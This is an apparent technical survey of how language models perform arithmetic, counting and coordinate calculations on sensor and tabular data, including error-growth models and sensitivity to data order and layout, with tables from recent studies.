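These errors seem to come from ordinary training rather than from the transformer architecture, which can add reliably. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) reports that an AI agent wrote an addition mechanism directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. In all ten sessions, the altered models made no mistakes on 3,000 test sums of up to 30 digits, even though the agent itself could run them only on numbers of up to 12 digits. A model fine-tuned on the same practice material still became less accurate as the numbers got longer.

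### How errors grow with length

The formula for copying a list without error applies to any chain of independent steps. If an answer has n risky steps and each fails with probability p, then

```
accuracy = (1 − p)^n
```

Bie and colleagues tested whether errors on close carries are independent, using sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. If a model gets each close carry wrong independently with probability p, then the probability that its first error comes after exactly i correct close carries is p(1 − p)^i. The observed positions of the first error were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. The main departure was that several models were less likely to fail on the last close carry than on earlier ones.

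Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reached a different result for whole answers. They sent about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with reasoning turned on and instructions not to write code. The eight tasks were:

- reversing a list
- repeatedly multiplying a value by one number and adding another
- choosing the non-adjacent list elements with the largest sum
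- solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle
- adding decimal numbers
- adding decimal numbers by a prescribed procedure
- adding binary numbers
- multiplying a long number by 7,869

They report that assuming independent errors for each output token does not fit the results well. In their alternative, the real model behaves like a copy, with slightly wrong parameters, of an imaginary transformer that always solves the task. Its attention therefore picks up some irrelevant tokens, and its final vector has a small error. The model outputs a wrong token when the length of this error exceeds a threshold τ.

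The largest error in an answer has q components, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance σ²c^(2α). Here c is the length of the task, such as the number of digits. If the contributions of different tokens are unrelated, the variance grows in proportion to c, so α = ½. If they all push in the same direction, it grows with c², so α = 1. Accuracy is the probability that the squares of the q components add up to less than τ²:

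```
accuracy = γ( q/2 , q / (2 r c^(2α)) ) / Γ(q/2)

where  r = q σ² / τ²
       γ(s, y) = integral of t^(s−1) e^(−t) from t = 0 to y
       Γ(s)    = the same integral from 0 to infinity
```

The noise rate r measures how large the errors are relative to the threshold, and q is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. Both depend on the model and the prompt.

The formula becomes much simpler for q = 2 and α = 1. In that case γ(1, y) = 1 − e^(−y) and Γ(1) = 1, so

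```
accuracy = 1 − exp( −1 / (r c²) )
```

The table below uses r = 0.0001. For comparison, the last column shows independent errors with p = 0.46%, chosen so that the two formulas agree at a length of 100.

| Length c | Threshold model | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Accuracy in the threshold model stays near 100% at shorter lengths and then drops steeply. A tester who tried only lengths up to 50 would see very few errors and have little warning of the failures at 200.

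The paper's main text gives the accuracy on very long tasks as falling in proportion to c^(−2αq), but the formula implies c^(−αq). When y is small, e^(−t) stays close to 1 over the whole integral, so γ(s, y) is approximately y^s / s. Substituting s = q/2 and y = q / (2rc^(2α)) gives

```
accuracy ≈ ( q / (2 r c^(2α)) )^(q/2) / Γ(q/2 + 1)
```

The exponent of c is 2α × q/2 = αq. An expansion in the paper's appendix gives the same exponent, so the one in the main text appears to be a slip. With q = 2 and α = 1, doubling the length of a very long task divides accuracy by four, whereas the main text's exponent would give a factor of sixteen.

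The formula fits most of the data well, but the explanation for it is less certain. Setting α to ½ fits the data about as well as setting it to 1. Raju and Netrapalli chose 1 because it makes q easier to interpret, yet on the repeated multiply-and-add task q was 13.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods at different lengths. The formula did fit when the prompt specified a digit-by-digit procedure, but q was then 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

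The fitted noise rates are still useful as a summary. At a length of 1/√r, the average squared error equals the threshold, and accuracy is between 55% and 68% for any q from 1 to 14. Converting the published values of r gives these lengths:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | 61 | 66 | 141 |
| Repeated multiply-and-add | 102 | 45 | 132 |
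| Adding two numbers | 16 | 16 | formula fails |
| Multiplying by 7,869 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The multiply-and-add task is the closest to sensor processing. It has the same form as a common method for smoothing a noisy channel, which computes each new value as, for example, 0.9 times the previous smoothed value plus 0.1 times the latest reading. At 100 Hz, smoothing one second of data takes about 100 steps.

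The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Bie and colleagues fixed the number of close carries at 15 and recorded where the first carry error occurred, excluding answers with other errors, such as misalignment. Raju and Netrapalli varied the length and counted every wrong answer. The chance of error could be the same at every carry within a 75-digit sum and still be higher in a longer sum. For the independent formula to reproduce the threshold column above, p would have to be 0.04% at length 50, 0.46% at 100 and 0.75% at 200.

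If irrelevant tokens cause the errors, labelling the relevant ones should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers as polynomials, which labelled each digit with its place, such as x³ for the thousands. This cut the model's noise rate from 0.022 to 0.0038, and it outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro given the ordinary prompt. Numbering each reading in a sensor prompt might have a similar effect, though it would use more tokens.

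### Models of late 2026

Newer models add long numbers much more accurately. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten models pairs of numbers to add, with 10 to 1,000 digits each, and shorter pairs to multiply, with 2 to 20 digits each. There were 20 problems at each length. Most ran at their highest reasoning setting, with up to 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and all worked in text without running code. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right and every sum of up to 100 digits. The longer sums separated the models:

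| Correct sums out of 20 | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Part of the improvement since Google's test may come from the extra reasoning, because Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer. Twenty problems per length is also a small sample. A model that gets all 20 right could still have an error rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence), and 60 correct sums across the three shortest lengths lower that limit only to about 5%.

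Many of the open-weight models' failures were easy to notice because the model ran out of tokens before finishing. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made errors, their answers were still complete and in the same form as correct ones, with 1 to 637 wrong digits, so a user would have no sign that anything was wrong.

Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, shows how much the surrounding text contributes to the problem. It uses a 0.8-billion-parameter model that solved 23 of the 220 problems when answering directly and 3 with reasoning. After training, the model receives three cells of a written sum at a time and outputs one step, while an ordinary program moves the view and records the output. Mohsenvand checked all 2,446 possible views. Because the model receives nothing else, its arithmetic is exact at any length, and it solved all 220 problems. Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of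 tests can give this guarantee for a model that reads its own earlier steps, as reasoning models do. Sketchpad's results fit Raju and Netrapalli's view that errors build up from irrelevant context, although its training also differs from that of ordinary models.

### Sums and means of many short readings

Adding a minute of readings from one axis means adding 6,000 short numbers. In the closest published test, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add. They then looked for the longest list that each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time.

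When models wrote out their reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 values, compared with 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that had to answer immediately, including the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could add no more than about six. Taking the majority answer from several attempts improved results only slightly.

How well GPT-5 would do on a longer recording depends on how its errors accumulate. These figures extrapolate from its score of 80% at 2,176 values, using the independent formula and the threshold model with q = 2 and α = 1:

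| Values | One axis of the wristband | Independent errors | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 minute, reduced to 10 Hz | 94% | almost 100% |
| 2,176 | 22 seconds at 100 Hz | 80% | 80% |
| 6,000 | 1 minute at 100 Hz | 54% | 19% |
| 18,000 | 3 minutes at 100 Hz | 16% | 2% |

The two formulas give very different answers for a full minute, and a single score is not enough to choose between them. Summing sensor readings may be easier than the test because it needs no dictionary lookup, or harder because the readings have more digits. The results from October 2026 suggest that newer models would get further, but adding two 1,000-digit numbers is a different task from adding thousands of short ones. Output length is also a limit. If a model writes each reading and the running total at five tokens per number, one axis takes 60,000 tokens per minute of readings.

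Sinha and colleagues also found that when models updated a running total turn by turn, those without reasoning became less accurate as the earlier turns contained more wrong totals, even when the researchers had planted them. This happened in larger models too, but not in Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on. The formula that assumes independent errors may therefore overestimate accuracy for a system that feeds readings to a model in batches and keeps the running total in the conversation.

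Long lists can also cause mistakes unrelated to carries. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes models that counted a term twice or left one out when adding many numbers. In one answer, a model added eight single-digit numbers in a single step and got 32 instead of 28.

How much an arithmetic error matters depends on the question. Suppose a model averages 100 readings of about 0.94 g. If the tenths digit of the total is off by one, the mean changes by only 0.001 g. If the model skips a reading but still divides by 100, the mean falls by 0.009 g. If it shifts the decimal point in one reading and adds 9.41 instead of 0.941, the mean rises by 0.085 g, or 9%. All three count as failures on a test that requires an exact total, but only the last would matter for most questions about activity.

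Models may estimate a mean from some of the readings instead of adding them all. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models describe time series, found that means were the most reliable of the four statistics it checked and that success did not depend on the length of the series. Minimum values were much less reliable, as one would expect if models were using only some of the readings. Twenty readings spread across a recording of 100 usually give a good idea of its mean, but they have only a 20% chance of including the lowest value. However, in tests that compared data given as digits with data given as plots, GPT-4o's error on means grew with the length of the list.

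An estimate is accurate enough to tell a resting heart rate from one during a run, but not for calibration or for detecting a slow drift, where the mean changes by a few thousandths of a g.

### Variances and thresholds

The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is more fragile than the mean, and the choice of method matters a great deal. For 0.941, 0.938 and 0.947, the mean is 0.942. The direct method subtracts it from each reading and averages the squares:

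```
(0.001² + 0.004² + 0.005²) / 3 = 0.000014
```

The textbook shortcut subtracts the square of the mean from the mean of the squares:

```
0.887378 − 0.887364 = 0.000014
```

Both variance formulas are correct, but the shortcut subtracts two nearly equal numbers. An error of 1 in the fourth decimal place of either number changes the result by 0.0001, which is seven times the variance. If the model rounds both numbers to three decimals, the result is zero, and a wrist with a slight tremor appears to be still.

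The direct method is less sensitive to an error in the mean, because a mean that is off by d adds only d² to the variance. But it takes four operations per reading, counting the addition needed for the mean and then a subtraction, a square and another addition. If GPT-5's implied error rate of about one in 10,000 applied to each operation, it would have a 78% chance of getting the whole calculation right on 600 readings, compared with 94% for the sum.

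To answer a threshold question, such as how many readings exceed 1.5 g, a model must compare each reading with the threshold and then count the matches. Models compare short decimals in the same format almost perfectly, so errors are more likely to come from counting.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) tested how accurately 12 open-weight models or pairs of models could count up to 20 short records scattered through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Without reasoning, median accuracy on the shortest passages was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

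Shan and colleagues examined two models closely. Without reasoning, both models spread their attention over all the records at once, which gave only a rough estimate of the total. With reasoning, they listed the records and attended to them one by one. Shan and colleagues approximate accuracy with reasoning as (1 − γ)^N, where N is the number of records and γ is the error rate per record, which depends on the length of the passage. With five records, the accuracy of the reasoning version of Ministral 3 8B fell from 96.7% at 1,000 tokens to 70% at 20,000, which implies that the error rate per record rose from 0.7% to 6.9%. Errors can therefore be roughly independent within one prompt and still become more frequent as the prompt grows.

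Counting threshold crossings is probably harder than counting records in an essay, because a reading of 1.52 g stands out less among other readings than a record does among sentences. Asking the model to list every crossing with its timestamp before giving a total would at least let a person or program check the list.

Some counting errors follow a pattern. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash counted lists of up to several hundred items, using a median of 1,800 reasoning tokens per list. On lists too long for it to count reliably, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit was usually right. In data sampled at 100 Hz, undercounting by 100 readings shortens the calculated time above a threshold by one second. It can also distort a mean, because a model that adds 297 readings correctly but divides by 197 gets a result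 51% too high.

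## Sensitivity to order and layout

A program that writes sensor data into a prompt has to put the channels and records in some order, even when the order has no meaning. Some reorderings keep all the information, so the answer should stay the same. Others describe a different event. Here is the wristband's recording again:

```
t,x,y,z
0.00,-0.125,0.318,0.941
0.01,-0.131,0.322,0.938
0.02,-0.127,0.328,0.947
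```

An equivalent version moves each column along with its name and each row along with its timestamp:

```
z,t,y,x
0.947,0.02,0.328,-0.127
0.938,0.01,0.322,-0.131
0.941,0.00,0.318,-0.125
```

But if the timestamps stay put and the readings move, the recording runs backwards:

```
t,x,y,z
0.00,-0.127,0.328,0.947
0.01,-0.131,0.322,0.938
0.02,-0.125,0.318,0.941
```

The y-axis reading now falls from 0.328 to 0.318 g instead of rising. Swapping only the labels y and z would also change the data, because gravity would act mostly along a different axis, as if the wearer had turned their arm. Whether the answer should change also depends on the question. All three versions have the same mean and maximum, so a question about either should get the same answer each time.

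The order of samples in time can matter a great deal. In *From Images to Signals* (2025), shuffling the samples in accelerometer recordings of hand gestures cut the accuracy of vision models classifying them from about 89% to 17%. Networks trained to forecast many channels can also depend heavily on channel order, although it should not matter. In *CPiRi* (2026), shuffling the channels at test time raised the error of two such networks, Informer by more than 400% and STID by 235%. These networks learn to identify each channel by its position, whereas a text prompt can label each channel by name.

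No published test seems to shuffle the channels of a real sensor prompt. The closest evidence on language models comes from tables, whose columns correspond to channels and rows to records.

### Irrelevant changes to a prediction task

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, generated artificial data, so that no model could have seen it in training. Each row had ten inputs and a target:

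```
Y = β1·X1 + β2·X2 + ... + β10·X10 + noise
```

GPT-4o-mini was given 10, 20 or 500 complete rows and asked to predict Y in a new one, without code execution. A copy of the model was also fine-tuned on 4,000 rows. With ten examples, the average error was about 0.9, compared with about 1.55 for always guessing the mean and 0.08 for linear regression on the 4,000 rows.

They then made five changes that should not affect the answer. They renamed the variables from "X0" to "First_Variable" and so on, shuffled the columns, cut the decimals from 15 to 10, replaced sentences with JSON, and reversed the order of the examples. For the fine-tuned copy, the last change was a different order of training rows. Their measure of sensitivity is

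```
sensitivity = |error after − error before| / error before
```

For normally distributed inputs, the results were:

| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 26% | 28% | 29% | 2% |
| Column order | 3% | 0.1% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Number of decimals | 2% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Sentences or JSON | 6% | 8% | 6% | 24% |
| Row order | 34% | 26% | 10% | 5% |

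The formula takes the absolute value, so an error that falls by a quarter counts the same as one that rises by a quarter. The largest figure, 82%, came from renaming the variables with ten examples and exponentially distributed inputs. The error before renaming was 0.875, so afterwards it was either 0.16 or 1.59. An error of 0.16 is hardly plausible with ten examples, because it would be close to the fine-tuned model's. Guessing the mean would give an error of 1.59, so the renaming probably made the predictions no better than that. Reversing the examples in the same setting raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48, or by 69%.

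Average error can hide changes in individual predictions. In one setting without fine-tuning, shuffling the columns moved the average error by only 0.08%, but the predictions changed significantly more than they did between repeated runs of an identical prompt. This larger change in predictions also occurred in every other setting without fine-tuning.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because the GPT-4o-mini results come from one dataset and one version of each change. The open-weight Llama-3-8B was also sensitive to all five changes, but none moved its error by more than 10%, and renaming the variables moved it by less than 3%.

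To look for a cause of this sensitivity to order, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius added up the attention from the tokens of each of Llama's answers to each example in the prompt. The totals formed a U shape, with more attention on the first and last examples than on those in the middle. Within each example, the first and last variables also received more attention than the others. When they shuffled the columns, the extra attention went to whichever variables were now at the ends. This could explain why order matters, but they did not test whether altering the attention would change the predictions. They also measured attention in Llama, the less sensitive of the two models.

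### Shuffled tables

In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models with ordinary questions about small tables, typically ten to twelve rows by four or five columns. They shuffled the rows and columns but kept the header at the top. Gemini 2.5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 against the correct one, without access to the table.

| Model and question set | Original | Random shuffle | Rows reversed | Columns reversed | Worst order found |
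|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, WTQ | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TATQA | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, WTQ | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, TATQA | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, FeTaQA | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5, WTQ | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5, TATQA | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
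| Gemini 2.5, FeTaQA | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The worst orders for Qwen and Llama come from a search that uses the model's gradients, so it works only on models whose weights are available. The largest model tested this way had 14 billion parameters. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, the last column comes from trial and error with 30 queries per question. The worst of many attempts would look bad even if the answers varied only by chance, so the single random shuffle is a better guide to ordinary use.

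Reversing the columns hurt performance more than reversing the rows in every case the table reports. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because moving a row leaves the text inside it intact, while moving a column changes every line of text. If the same holds for sensor data, the order of the channels matters more than the order of the timestamped records.

In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified the sports competition with the highest average attendance in the original table. Given a shuffled version, it retyped most of the table, garbled several of the numbers and never gave the competition as its final answer. Its attention to the cell with the correct answer fell to less than a quarter of its level on the original table, and its attention between the end of one row and the start of the next rose. In a CSV recording, the z value that ends one line also comes just before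 the timestamp of the next, so values from separate readings are adjacent only because of the layout.

These drops may overstate the problem for sensor data. A financial table may have a second header row, or subheadings that lose their meaning when the rows below them move, while a log of accelerations has no subheadings or totals. Dong and colleagues removed questions that depend on position, such as those about the first or last row, but they kept only the top row fixed when they shuffled the rows. GPT-4o lost 28 points on the financial tables of TATQA and only 4 on FeTaQA. All three question sets are also public, so the models may have seen the tables in their original order during training.

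### Models of late 2026

In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (October 2026) measured the share of individual decisions that changed with the layout, which average scores can't show. They also repeated each request unchanged to separate the effect of the layout from ordinary randomness. In one task, a model classified a single record, for example by predicting whether a person would donate blood again. The original layout listed the column names and descriptions first, then the bare values, much like a CSV file.

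| Decisions that changed | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request again | 13% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Columns shuffled | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| Columns reversed | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| JSON | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| Sentences | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| Markdown table | 17% | 12% | 16% |

The two open-weight models almost never changed their decisions when asked again, so nearly all of their changes came from altering the layout. GPT-6 Luna is harder to judge because it ran with random sampling and changed 13% of its decisions even when the layout stayed the same. Shuffling the columns raised this rate by about 7 percentage points. Luna also ran with reasoning turned off, and the test did not include the strongest models available that autumn.

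Shuffling the columns changed F1 by only −2.2 to +2.3 points, because the decisions that changed were correct about as often as they were wrong. If a software update reordered the channels of an activity tracker with this fault, the tracker might relabel a fifth of a user's minutes while its average accuracy stayed about the same.

Zhang, Ye and Zha explain the pattern with the margin between the two most probable answers:

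```
margin = log p(chosen answer) − log p(next best answer)
```

A new layout shifts the margin slightly, so it changes only close decisions, where the shift is enough to take the margin below zero. The researchers also tested decision models, a newer type of system that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text. The explanation fits these models well. Using only the margins and an assumed small random shift, the researchers predicted how often the models changed their decisions.

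Data written as JSON or as sentences, which both put each variable's name next to its value, scored higher than bare values. JSON raised F1 by 4.0 points for GPT-6 Luna, 7.4 for Qwen and 3.7 for Llama, and sentences raised it by similar amounts. The advantage disappeared when the models checked claims against whole tables, where CSV, Markdown and JSON all scored within about three points of the original layout. *TABVERSE* (2026) also found that Gemini 3 Flash came first and GPT-5.2 second whether the tables were in HTML, LaTeX or Markdown. The extra tokens for names are probably worth it for a few summary values, such as a night's heart rate and hours of sleep, but are harder to justify for a minute of raw acceleration.

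More worryingly, Qwen3.8-27B changed fewer of its decisions when the researchers attached the names to the wrong values (12%) than when they shuffled the columns with their correct names (20%). Only the wrong names change the meaning of a record, so the model should have ignored the shuffling. The wrong names lowered its F1 score by 8 points. GPT-6 Luna responded more appropriately, changing 39% of its decisions when the names were wrong.

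The order of the possible answers can matter as much as the order of the data. Reversing the answers changed 27% of Llama's decisions and 14% of Qwen's, but had almost no effect on GPT-6 Luna beyond its usual randomness. A decision model that OpenAI built on GPT-6 Luna changed 23% of its decisions, and at least 92% of its changes across the three tasks favoured the answer that now came first. A prompt that asks whether someone was "walking, sitting or cycling" may therefore get more reports of walking than one that lists cycling first.

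### Position in a long list

Sensor data can trigger order effects even if nobody shuffles it. Suppose somebody asks whether a sensor's wearer was mostly active or mostly at rest. The readings are in time order, but the answer depends only on how many fall into each group, so it should be the same whether the active period came in the morning or the afternoon.

In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 models 2,000 short text items, each easy to classify by itself, and asked which of two labels was more common. The split was always 1,100 to 900, and only the order changed. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst order. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average accuracy, 82%, with a gap of 40 points. GPT-5.4 nano averaged 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, with a gap of 70 points.

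Models generally did best when the items with the majority label came first, and more than half did worst when those items were in the middle. Chen and colleagues found a possible reason in 222 reasoning traces that had led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly went through items from the beginning, usually stopping within the first 200. The pattern was still visible with only 100 items. Instructions to process every item, or to count in groups and add up the totals, did not consistently help. The models could write at most 20,000 tokens, or ten per item, but when the researchers raised the limit to 100,000 for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it remained strongly sensitive to order.

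Models can find important readings more reliably at the end of a table than at the start. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked models to find faulty rows in a table, such as those with missing or impossible values. When a block of faulty rows moved from the top of the table to the bottom, the share of cases in which the model found all of them rose from 44% to 61% for GPT-5 Mini, from 61% to 73% for Qwen Plus and from 48% to 59% for MiniMax-M2.5. Spreading the faulty rows out made them harder to find. With code execution, moving the rows made less difference, and GPT-5 Mini's share rose only from 69% to 72%. A model that checks a temperature log by reading it directly may therefore miss three isolated dropouts but catch three in a row.

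Some prompts include labelled examples, such as sample recordings of walking and cycling, and the order of these examples also affects accuracy. *Order Matters* (2025) compared the effect of reordering a set of examples with that of choosing a different set. For GPT-5 Nano, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across orders and 2.0 across sets. For Gemma-3 27B, the figures were 1.6 and 2.6. These effects are much smaller than the changes in the tests with 2,000 items.

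### Remedies and their cost

The cheapest remedy is a fixed order, which adds no cost per request. A program can sort the records by time, always write the channels in the same sequence and use one format for every device. Clef, one of the decision models, sorts the possible answers before processing them, and reversing the order in which they were given changed no more of its decisions than repeating the request did.

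A fixed order makes answers consistent but not necessarily correct. If a model overlooks the middle of a list, it will miss the same readings every time, and the user will no longer see the disagreement between answers that could have revealed the problem. Users should therefore compare several orders on labelled recordings before adopting one.

Telling the model that order is irrelevant is almost as easy but less dependable. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius added a sentence saying this after the reversed examples. The change in error fell from 69% to 44% with ten examples and from 32% to 15% with twenty, but rose from 2% to 6% with 500.

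Averaging over several orders costs more. A three-axis recording has 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 channel orders, and adding a three-axis gyroscope raises the number to 720. In practice, a program would try a random sample. If a numerical answer varies between orders with standard deviation s, the average over K random orders varies with

```
s / √K
```

so five orders remove a little over half of the variation. Three rotations (xyz, yzx and zxy) are enough to put each of three channels in each position once. They also triple the input, from 90,000 tokens for a minute of wristband data to 270,000. Averaging can't remove an error that every order shares.

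Combining answers from several formats can also take many more requests than using one format that works just as well. When Zhang, Ye and Zha combined answers from five formats, F1 rose by 2.0 to 6.4 points for six of their seven models, at five times the number of requests. But the best single alternative format did about as well or better. Where no format is clearly best, it makes sense to repeat only the doubtful cases. Asking again about the quarter of records with the least confident answers took one extra request per record on average and gave the language models 64% to 86% of the gain. For these models, though, measuring confidence meant drawing ten answers to each request, which adds computation.

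Varying the order is more useful when searching for faults, because the program can merge the findings from each pass. Zhang, Fan and colleagues had Qwen Plus inspect each table five times. It found all the faulty rows in 79% of cases when the row order changed each time, compared with 59% when the order stayed the same. The share of correct final answers to questions about the tables rose less, from 61% to 65%, and that difference could be due to chance. False alarms were also more common with shuffled orders: of 13 tables with no relevant faults, 10 had at least one row flagged, compared with 8 when the order was repeated. This method can work on a sensor log only if every record keeps its timestamp.

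A more thorough solution is to give the model no information about irrelevant order. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes assigning the same positions to interchangeable parts of a prompt. This requires changing the model, so it isn't an option for someone using an unmodified commercial model.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined three families of networks designed for tables, which take in numbers directly instead of text. One of them, Mitra, has no information about column positions, and shuffling the columns leaves its predictions unchanged apart from tiny numerical differences. In the other two, column order could shift accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Removing position information from the newer versions of both made them insensitive to certain reorderings, with no loss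 of accuracy on the main tests.

Removing too much information about the columns is dangerous, however. Take records with three yes-or-no columns in which the correct answer is simply the value of the first. A network that can't tell the columns apart knows only how many are "yes":

| Number of "yes" values | Possible records | Most it can get right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
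| 3 | 1 | 1 |

It can get at most 6 of the 8 records right, or 75%, however much it trains. The loss can be larger in practice. When Biloš and colleagues removed information about column positions from an early version of the TabICL network, it lost 44 percentage points on a dataset whose columns all have the same distribution. Mitra did well on the same data. They attribute this partly to Mitra receiving the labels of the example rows early in its processing.

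Accelerometer channels are also easy to confuse, because the x and y axes often have similar ranges. An input format that doesn't rely on channel order must still label each value "x" or "y", or the model can't distinguish forward movement from sideways movement. The format must also include a time for each sample, or the model will treat a gesture and its reverse as the same movement.

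## Distances, directions and shapes from coordinates

A GPS receiver in a phone or watch reports latitude and longitude, which are angles in degrees. Most questions about a recorded track concern distances, directions or shapes, such as how far somebody ran or whether they stayed inside a park. A model that answers by direct reading therefore needs trigonometry as well as arithmetic. It also must not confuse the two angles. Swapping the latitude and longitude of Paris (48.86, 2.35) puts the point in the Indian Ocean off Somalia.

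### From degrees to metres

The shortest route between two points on a globe follows a great circle, whose centre is the centre of the Earth. The haversine formula gives its length d from the latitudes φ1 and φ2, the differences in latitude and longitude Δφ and Δλ, and the Earth's radius R, about 6,371 km:

```
a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ1 · cos φ2 · sin²(Δλ/2)
d = 2R · arcsin(√a)
```

Take two places in Brazil, at (−2.13, −47.56) and (−22.63, −47.05):

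```
Δφ = 20.50°   Δλ = 0.51°
sin²(10.25°)                            = 0.031664
cos(2.13°) · cos(22.63°) · sin²(0.255°) = 0.000018
a = 0.031682   √a = 0.17799
arcsin(0.17799) = 0.17895 radians
d = 2 × 6,371 km × 0.17895 = 2,280 km
```

Without code, a model has to calculate every sine, cosine and root itself. Some errors are easy to spot. For example, if the model leaves the arcsine in degrees, the calculated distance is about 130,000 km, more than three times the Earth's circumference.

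For points close together the ground is nearly flat, and a simpler calculation is enough:

```
north = 111,195 m × Δφ
east  = 111,195 m × cos φ × Δλ
d     = √(north² + east²)
```

Suppose a phone in London records (51.50740, −0.12780) and then (51.50749, −0.12766). The second point is 10.0 m north and 9.7 m east of the first, so the distance is 13.9 m. A model that omits the cosine of the latitude, which accounts for lines of longitude converging towards the poles, gets 18.5 m, a plausible-looking but wrong distance.

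The choice of formula also matters. Another textbook method, the spherical law of cosines, first finds the cosine of the angle between the points. For points 10 m apart, that cosine is 0.9999999999988, so a model that rounds it to ten decimals gets a distance of zero.

### Rounded coordinates

Rounding costs more here than the number of decimals suggests, because a degree is so large.

| Decimals kept | Step in latitude | Step in longitude, London | Largest error in position |
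|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,112 m | 692 m | 655 m |
| 3 | 111 m | 69 m | 65 m |
| 4 | 11 m | 7 m | 6.5 m |
| 5 | 1.1 m | 0.7 m | 0.65 m |
| 6 | 0.11 m | 0.07 m | 0.07 m |

Coordinates with four decimals are precise enough to find the right street but not to measure movement. If a person walks north at 1.4 metres per second, their printed latitude stays the same for about eight seconds, then jumps by 11 m. Their speed calculated from one second to the next is zero most of the time and 40 km/h at each jump. On a diagonal route, the north and east jumps mostly fall in different seconds, so the printed track is a staircase that can be up to 41% longer than the route. Rounding also distorts direction. The London phone moved on a bearing of 44° (clockwise from north), but its rounded coordinates give 32°.

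A tokenizer that groups digits in threes uses four tokens for both 51.5074 and 51.507412, so there is little reason to drop the fifth and sixth decimal places.

### How well models apply the formulas

Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, tested 14 models on 57,800 questions about coordinates and places, or rather on the 30% of them set aside for testing. Nine of the 17 tasks are pure calculation on coordinates and eight call for knowledge of real places. The coordinates come from GeoNames, a public database of cities. No model could run code or use other tools. The results date from February 2026, and these are the scores on five of the calculation tasks:

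| Model | Distance | Bearing | Conversion to a map grid | Interpolation | Polygon area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 90.8 | 71.4 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9 | 99.2 | 84.2 | 52.1 | 53.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.9 | 99.8 | 79.4 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.1 | 97.5 | 59.0 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 84.5 | 20.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.2 | 45.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
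| Mean of all 14 | 90.6 | 77.6 | 39.3 | 16.1 | 11.0 |

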